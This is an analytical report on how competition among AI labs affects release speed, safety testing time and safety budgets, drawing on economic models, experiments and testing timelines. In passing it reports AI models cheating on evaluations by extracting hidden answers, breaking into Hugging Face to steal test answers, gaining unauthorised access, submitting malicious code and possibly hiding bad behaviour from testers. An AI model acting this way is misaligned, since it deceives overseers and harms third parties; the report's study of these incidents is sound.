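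In the first period, a firm can either release its technology, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend the period testing it, which catches an unsafe technology with probability β. The two technologies may share flaws, and the correlation ρ measures how strongly their risks are linked. Firms that release together split the market and its profits or liabilities equally. If one firm releases a safe technology first and the other joins in the second period, the first keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half.

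The game can produce opposite problems, as in the two examples below. In both, L is 1, the second period counts as much as the first, and the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. In the left-hand example, the risk is 52%, tests are perfect and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. In the right-hand one, the risk is 60%, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe technologies and the first firm keeps 55%.

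| First-period choices | Expected profit with perfect tests | Expected profit with weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.240 each | 0.069 each |
| One releases, the other waits | 0.248 for the early firm, 0.192 for the other | 0.020 for the early firm, 0.180 for the other |
| Both release | 0.220 each | 0.100 each |

With perfect tests, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. If the other waits, a firm earns 0.248 by releasing early and 0.240 by waiting. If the other releases early, the firm earns 0.220 by doing the same and 0.192 by waiting. Both therefore release untested products and earn 0.220 each, although each would have earned 0.240 if both had waited.

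With weaker tests, each firm always does better by waiting, even though both would earn more if both released. Each would rather let the other take the risk and learn from the result. The researchers call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. The public may prefer the delay if an unsafe release would do great harm.

For perfect tests, Choi and colleagues give an exact condition for a race to the bottom:

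δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½) > λL − (1 − λ)

Here δ is the weight of the second period. The left side is the gain from getting ahead of the rival, and the right side is the expected loss from releasing in the first period without testing. In the left-hand example, the gain is 0.048 and the expected loss is 0.040. If the technologies had unrelated flaws, the gain would fall to 0.023, which is less than the expected loss but more than half of it. A firm that releases alongside its rival bears only half of the first-period loss, so releasing would be worthwhile if the rival released but not if it waited. There would therefore be two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release because each expects the other to.

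Cheap copying can therefore either weaken or strengthen the incentive to rush. If customers can easily switch to a rival that catches up within weeks, k is close to one half and a lab gains little by rushing. But labs that copy each other's methods are more likely to share flaws. That raises ρ and makes both technologies more likely to turn out safe and compete for the same customers, which increases the reward for being first. A lab that expects early users to stay, as some did on OpenRouter, has a similar reason to hurry. The main version of the model also leaves out the most visible effect of a cheap rival, because it assumes that firms split the market without lowering prices.

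Liability can correct part of the problem. Let L be a firm's liability for an unsafe release and D the total harm it would cause, both measured as multiples of the profit from a safe release. If consumers gain C dollars for every dollar of that profit, a single firm makes the choice that is best for society when L = D/(1 + C). With D at 30 and C at 2, liability should be 10 times the profit from a safe release. Even then, two competing firms can release too early, because this liability doesn't remove the advantage of going first.

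### When rivals can hold each other back

Real labs can watch each other and change course, which gives them a chance to reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, where 0 means pausing and 1 means racing. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm passes that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits forever.

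Before any disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(α·Aᵢ − β·Aⱼ)

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm can race or pace. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold allows, which carries no risk.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ, the rate at which disasters occur whenever the leader is above the threshold. Each firm's profits grow faster when both race than when both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower than that, the firms find the extra profit worth the risk, and no pacing arrangement lasts. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because it loses its own progress without stopping its rival's. The leader is better off slowing down whatever its rival does only when λ is higher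 than (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard λ | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects from the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable. In one of their examples, this constant hazard is 0.9, so both firms would prefer to pace together. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if the rival never slows, compared with 0.3448 from racing. A lab in that position could want a slower industry and still refuse to slow down first.

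The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other break away. Faster safety progress helps by lowering both cutoffs, which fall to 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. But if the firms are far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety research to catch up may not be worthwhile, and they race anyway.

A threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that rivals see a capability only when a firm deploys it, after a lag L. A cheating firm can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

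The longest lag that pacing can survive depends strongly on the hazard. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the limit is about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. Firms that are less afraid of disaster therefore need to see each other's progress about seven times sooner. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models can shorten the lag without the lab having to publish them.

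This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in whose model teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The results differ because those teams choose only once, so knowing more can help them overtake a rival but not enforce an agreement. Labs train and release models repeatedly, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game. But that game has only two firms, and a small group of labs that agreed to pace their development would still have to worry about a lab outside the agreement.

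Fiercer competition for profits doesn't necessarily make pacing harder in this model. If rivals sell closer substitutes, each one's progress hurts the other more, so β is higher. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. The firms gain less from racing together, so they can agree to pace at a lower level of danger, though they can still get stuck in a race.

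### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a constant share x of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

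Lab n tries to maximise

(chance that no catastrophe happens) × e^(−rT) × (Π·pₙ + B)

T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is its monthly discount rate. The lab earns B if it survives, whether or not it wins the race, and an extra prize Π if it becomes the commercial leader. Its chance of winning the prize, pₙ, depends on when it finishes relative to its rivals. In the main calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5.

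Delay makes the takeoff safer because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Gan measures this with V, the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the labs together benefit from another month as long as V is at least r, which is 0.25% a month. A lab racing on its own accepts another month only if

V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

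N is the number of labs, κ is how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The 0.75% is three times the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates for the industry. The 7.5% comes from the chance of taking the prize from a rival. A racing lab therefore requires a month of delay to add 33 times as much safety as the labs would require if they decided together.

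| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, early arrival doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

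Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them from the model. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and chose κ to fit. With these settings, the model gives 69 months under a common rule. The table is therefore better evidence about the direction and rough size of the effect than about real timetables. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

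Slowing down also takes a much larger cut in research than one might expect. If x₀ is the original research share and T₀ the original takeoff period, the new period T follows from

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε · (e^(γT₀) − 1)

In the calibration, ε is one half, so quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed of progress at a given capability. Computing power doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every 12 months, and e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12). For the original period of 18 months, this is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% makes x₀/x equal to 2, and the square root of 2 is 1.41. The right side of the equation becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. Since 2^1.84 is about 3.59, the new period is 1.84 × 12, or 22.1 months.

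Halving its research share gains the lab only about four months, because the cut reduces its speed at any given moment by 29% and its growing stock of chips gradually makes up for the loss. To stretch the takeoff to 69 months, labs have to cut research from 50% to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to a pause. By the same formula, the cut from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's pacing example would lengthen the takeoff from about 16.5 to 23.5 months.

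One lab's restraint does much less than a common rule. If one of the three drops to 0.06% by itself, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's commitment, but in both models rivals slow down somewhat if one firm slows down enough.

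Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the race to the same pace as the common rule. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier. Extra research by one lab then brings every lab's arrival date forward equally, so it can't help that lab win the prize. It also makes every lab's models more dangerous, including its own, so the lab takes the full increase in danger into account. Openness therefore removes both reasons for labs to race harder than they would choose to as a group.

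Actual open-weight releases are far from this ideal. A lab that publishes a model's weights usually keeps much of its research private, and it has already had the model to itself for some time. Publication also helps foreign labs, which the economic model leaves out. As Dean Ball argued, open weights could still slow frontier development by making the next training run less rewarding, but that mechanism is different from the one in the economic model.

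In Gan's model, a cheap, close rival might slow a race in two ways. If customers can switch easily, a head start matters less, and halving its importance cuts research from 50% to 8%. If price competition permanently shrinks the winner's prize from half to a quarter of the industry's final value, research also falls to about 8%. But if cheap imitation adds a fourth lab at the frontier, research rises to its maximum. That last result assumes that an extra lab doesn't add to total danger when all labs choose the same research share. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

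In Gan's model, more safety spending reduces risk less than it otherwise would, because labs respond by racing harder. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. That leaves nothing for customers, which no real lab could afford. The model probably exaggerates how hard labs would race, because customers' payments aren't part of the labs' goal in it.

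### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play a race game. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of those people. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one.

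The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied got 50 each. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk and kept their round payments.

Players who never changed their choice would earn these average amounts over a race of the expected nine rounds:

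| Maximum setback risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, these players do best by playing Safe against a rival who always plays Safe, and Unsafe against one who always plays Unsafe. This resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where whether the firms race depends on expectations.

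The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a 90% maximum risk than at 60%, but they found almost no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The main findings come from exploratory analysis done after these predictions failed, so they need confirmation.

In the main analysis, a rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of doing the same were about 2.3 times as high in the models without interaction effects. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also had about a third higher odds of choosing it later, before the researchers accounted for what happened during the race.

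The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in a model that included the player's first move, and it wasn't significant without it. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The simpler models showed no effect of falling behind.

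The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that laggards cut corners. Even the copying result shows only an association, because both players' choices depend on what happened earlier in the race. The experiment also can't show what happens when competition gets stronger, because the researchers varied the private risk while every player faced one rival under the same competitive rules.

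*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups, but with AI models as the players. Seven models played versions of the game with up to five competitors, and adding players had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company would behave.

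### One large prize and many small ones

Most of these models describe a race for one large prize, while labs in a price war compete for customers continually. A price cut can take a rival's sales immediately without bringing anyone closer to transformative AI. None of the main results include a buyer who compares two AI models and chooses the cheaper one. Gan's labs serve customers, but his model doesn't count the revenue. Fudenberg and Koh include profits throughout the race, but their firms don't set prices and pay nothing for development, so a firm can't run short of money for safety.

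Several of these models also treat safety effort as fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and in Gan's, labs can't choose their safety share. In Choi and colleagues' model, the only drawback of testing is the time a firm spends waiting. These results are about how fast labs develop or release AI, which affects how much safety work they can finish beforehand. Competitors can give up safety for speed in the models by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but only in a race to be first.

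A price war could make labs hurry more or less. Lower margins make the next AI model less valuable, which would weaken the incentive to hurry in an economic model like Gan's. But a lab with thin margins and large chip contracts may need the next model's revenue sooner. Predicting which effect is larger would require an economic model that includes prices, debts, a safety budget that the lab can cut, and a series of releases instead of a single race.

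## How much time safety testing gets before a release

In most of the economic models, labs under competitive pressure spend less time making their AI safer. Outsiders can partly check whether real labs do this, because some evaluators and system cards give testing dates. Until mid-2024, outside experts could spend months testing OpenAI's models before release. Since then, outside testers have usually had three days to three weeks.

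### Why testing takes weeks

Testers first need a test that is hard enough, and old tests lose their value once most models pass them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

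Testers then try to find out everything the model can do. A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or may just need the right tools, instructions or time to reason. Testers may also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of a dangerous task, to find out what a determined attacker could make it do.

Safety tests that use long tasks can take weeks. Suppose testers run each of 200 tasks five times, and each run takes four hours. If the lab's usage limits allow 20 runs at once, the 4,000 hours of testing take just over eight days. Someone then has to read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. At 15 minutes each, the 1,000 transcripts would take one person more than six 40-hour weeks.

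A test result can be meaningless if evaluators don't read the model's attempts carefully. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models.

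If testers find a problem, the lab has to fix it and test again. This took Anthropic about two weeks after Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Automation mostly shortens the time spent running tests and reading transcripts. If an AI model in the example picked out a tenth of the transcripts for a person to read, the reading would take 25 hours instead of 250, though nobody would see the problems the model missed. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic's automated behavioural audit puts each model through roughly 2,000 scenarios, which would be very slow to do by hand. Automation helps less with inventing tests for new abilities, and it doesn't stop models from recognising tests.

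### The 2025 reports of shorter testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had just days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The *Financial Times*'s sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless" and said more powerful models needed more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

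Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A few days of testing might not have been enough to find them.

OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the *Financial Times* reported that it had done this only with older, less capable ones. OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, and then continued to develop the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

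OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain why OpenAI's own staff needed less time, but it could not explain why outside testers felt they had too little.

In 2025, some labs also published their safety results after releasing a model, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI launched its deep research tool in early February and published the system card near the end of the month. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card and added one in August. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Early customers had to choose a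 model without knowing the results, though a late report doesn't show that the testing was short.

### How long outside testers have had

Most of the periods below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model to collect statements from system cards and evaluators' reports and then checked some of them. The last row comes from METR (2026).

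| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
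| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
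| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The table probably exaggerates the drop after GPT-4o. The first two rows cover many experts who tried successive versions of a model, while the later rows mostly cover one organisation's work on a nearly finished model. Labs also run their own tests, which can start earlier. The table covers only two companies, and only their releases with a published testing duration.

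METR's testing periods haven't become steadily shorter. It had six days with o1-preview, three weeks with GPT-5 and two working weeks with Opus 5.5. Its work on o3 lasted at least 15 days, so the *Financial Times* report of "days" didn't apply to every tester. UK AISI's period, by contrast, fell from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 12 days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

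The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations of serious risks. METR first received GPT-5 exactly four weeks before its release but worked on it for only three. Every later period in the table is at most half the code's recommended minimum.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. In the earlier example, a limit of five runs at once instead of 20 would stretch eight days of testing to 33. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these conditions on companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

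Even with two weeks, testers may have to limit what they examine. METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. It examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, or would do so with the new model, but didn't assess whether Opus 5.5 was aligned.

Sometimes a tester gets no time with a model before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before the model's September release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Haste may not have been the reason, because Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations as a result.

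### Do cheaper models get lighter testing?

A lab can spend less time testing a cheaper model by comparing it with a stronger one it has already tested. If the stronger model can't help design a new biological weapon, a weaker model with similar training probably can't either. The comparison is less reliable for a model's behaviour, because a less capable model can be easier to trick or more willing to break rules.

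In 2026, Anthropic compared the capabilities of new models with those of its existing ones. In its *System Card* for Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic noted that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. It still tested Sonnet 5 in several risk areas and rated its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In its *System Card* for Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic based its risk assessment partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5. UK AISI also tested Opus 5's cybersecurity abilities, so the comparison didn't completely replace outside testing.

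Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of a cheaper model that didn't get lighter testing. Anthropic released it during the price war, only three weeks after Fable 5.1. Yet Nolan reports that Anthropic described the model's alignment testing as its most rigorous to date. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 the level of cybersecurity and biology safeguards previously reserved for Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the tests included longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

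Opus 5.5 was cheap but not weak, so its testing doesn't show that weak, cheap models get the same treatment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or beat Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, so Anthropic couldn't assume that it was less dangerous. The company seems to decide how much to test based on a model's abilities rather than its price. The claim about rigour is also Anthropic's own, and METR's evaluation can't confirm it because METR didn't examine alignment.

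Even with more testing, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a known weakness. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the safeguards that customers' requests pass through, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic relied on those safeguards to make up for this, and set its cybersecurity filters to block more than usual while it worked on reducing false alarms.

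OpenAI published no system card for the cheaper GPT-4.1 in 2025. A year later, it reported on the cyberattack abilities of all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna) and set safeguards for each model to match. The company seems to document its cheaper models better than it used to, but it hasn't published how long it tested Terra and Luna, so outsiders can't tell whether they got less testing time than Sol.

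### Harm before release

Testing before release comes too late to prevent harm that models cause during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its models broke in to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Security teams at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems.

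More testing time before release wouldn't have prevented this incident. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI and METR had already evaluated it for release. OpenAI would have needed stronger isolation and monitoring before it ran the hacking test.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases of unauthorised access by Claude models, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low after incidents during evaluations.

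Internal use can also reveal problems that release tests miss. During limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods, OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not caught. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, so labs also need close monitoring and a way to pause or withdraw a model.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training. METR makes a related argument that if a future model shows less bad behaviour, evaluators can't tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether the lab fixed the problem or the model learned to hide it. To find out, they would need deep access to the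 lab's internal systems. The embedded evaluators of late 2026 may have some of that access.

### Did competition shorten testing?

The most direct evidence is what the *Financial Times'* sources said about OpenAI's motive. They were anonymous, but people involved in a release are well placed to know why it was rushed. The timing also fits, since OpenAI had no close rival when it tested GPT-4 and several by the time it tested o3.

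Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6 and the complaints to Axios suggest that many outside testers could not finish their work in the time they had. If automation were the main reason for shorter testing, they should have been able to. Automation is still a plausible reason for shorter testing inside the labs, which have far more computing power and can run as many copies of a model as they like.

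Models that cheat on tests or recognise when they are being tested take longer to evaluate. This helps explain why two weeks of testing provides less assurance than before, but it doesn't explain well why testing periods have become shorter. A lab that set its schedule by what testers needed would have given them more time.

A better alternative explanation for shorter testing is that labs release models more often. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in just over four months. Each was a smaller step than GPT-4 had been, so testers could reuse earlier work and had fewer new abilities to look for. Even so, UK AISI spent less than three weeks in total on the three models. Competition is one reason labs release so often, so it may still contribute to shorter testing.

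The dates since 2024 provide little evidence that stronger competition keeps shortening outside testing. METR's testing periods got longer between late 2024 and August 2025, even though DeepSeek's R1 was released during that time. During the price war of 2026, METR had about as long to test Opus 5.5 as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the year before, and OpenAI slowed its Astra model to do more work on safeguards. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 are evidence of shorter testing, but they came before the price war. Competition probably contributed to the large drop in testing time after GPT-4, but the effect of cheaper rivals since then is unclear.

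A better test would compare similar models from the same lab, some with a close rival and some without, but labs don't publish enough dates for that.

### Evidence from structural biology

Economists have made a similar comparison in structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates each structure and scores its quality on objective measures, such as the finest detail the experiment could resolve.

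Their main sample has 20,434 structures. They measured each structure's potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite it, using facts that scientists would have known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th percentile. Scientists also finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months faster, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

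Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. Controlling for the size and complexity of the protein reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary scientists with publicly funded structural genomics groups, whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The comparison uses this equation, shown here without its controls:

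quality = α + β·P + λ·N + δ·(P × N) + ε

P is the structure's potential, and N is 1 for ordinary scientists and 0 for the structural genomics groups. β captures any effect of important proteins being harder for everyone. δ measures how much more quality falls with potential among the ordinary scientists, who race. Hill and Stein estimated δ at −0.0121. High-potential and low-potential structures differed by 32 points in P, so the estimated effect of competition was 32 × −0.0121, or about −0.4 standard deviations.

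They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined working on a project. Some read that another team was probably working on the same thing, and the rest read that this was unlikely.

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary scientists | 2.5 months shorter (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, net of the structural genomics pattern | Over 4 months shorter (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
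| Likely rival against unlikely rival, in the experiment | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

In the experiment, scientists who expected a rival planned to finish about a third sooner but skip very few checks. They may have been reluctant to admit they would skip more, or expected to work faster. An AI lab could likewise shorten its testing period and still run nearly as many checks, so the number of days spent testing is an imperfect measure of how careful it was.

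Hill and Stein's results make it more plausible that competition shortens testing at AI labs, but they don't show how large the effect would be, because the incentives differ. A lab that releases its model second can still sell it, whereas scientists get most of the credit for a protein structure by being first. Labs also face lawsuits and government action if a rushed product causes harm, but a low-quality protein structure mostly inconveniences other scientists.

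Rushed work also costs money to repair. Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971. An AI lab can often repair a closed model more cheaply after release, by retraining it or adding a filter.

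## How much money, computing power and staff safety work gets

A lab can keep its testing schedule and still weaken its safety work, for example by giving safety researchers fewer chips or moving engineers from safety to product work. Rivals with cheaper models could push it to do this by reducing its profits or by forcing it to use more chips to serve customers. The few published figures suggest that chips were scarcer than money in 2026, at least at Anthropic.

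### How a price cut reaches the safety budget

Suppose a lab sells a unit of AI work for $1.00 and spends $0.10 serving it, which leaves $0.90 for research, safety and everything else. If competition forces the price down to $0.20, the lab keeps only $0.10 per unit and has to sell nine times as many units to have the same total left over.

The extra units also need chips. If the lab has 100 chips and used 10 for customers, 85 for capability research and 5 for safety, it now needs 90 for customers, which leaves 10 for research and safety. If it cuts both in proportion, safety drops from five chips to about half a chip. The lab can rent more chips, but it now earns less on each sale to pay for them.

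The outcome changes if serving gets cheaper too. When the price falls from p₀ to p₁ and the serving cost from c₀ to c₁, the lab keeps its total margin if volume rises by a factor of

(p₀ − c₀) / (p₁ − c₁)

If serving costs fall because each unit needs less computation, the number of chips for customers changes by that factor times c₁/c₀.

| Serving cost after the price cut | Margin per unit | Volume needed | Chips needed for customers |
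|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (no saving) | $0.10 | 9 times | 9 times |
| $0.07 (30% saving) | $0.13 | 6.9 times | 4.8 times |
| $0.02 (80% saving) | $0.18 | 5 times | No change |

In the last row, the serving cost falls as fast as the price, and research and safety work lose no chips. The middle row is closer to OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna in July, since the engineering savings OpenAI reported would lower costs by roughly 30%.

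Sales volume also has to grow enough to make up for the lower price. If customers buy only three times as much after the price cut, the lab in the middle row earns $0.39 for every $0.90 it earned before. It must then cut spending, borrow, or ask investors to cover the gap.

A lab can also lose margin without cutting any price if customers switch to cheaper models. Ara Kharazian of Ramp told Nolan that businesses were switching to cheaper models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, while the labs were also cutting the prices of their most expensive models.

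### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its share prospectus on November 2, 2026, so the price war's cost can now be compared with the company's other expenses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, roughly a tenth less than it would have risen without the cuts and discounts.

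| Millions of US dollars | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Compute and infrastructure | About 5,600 | 9,863 |
| Operating profit or loss | 974 | −567 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

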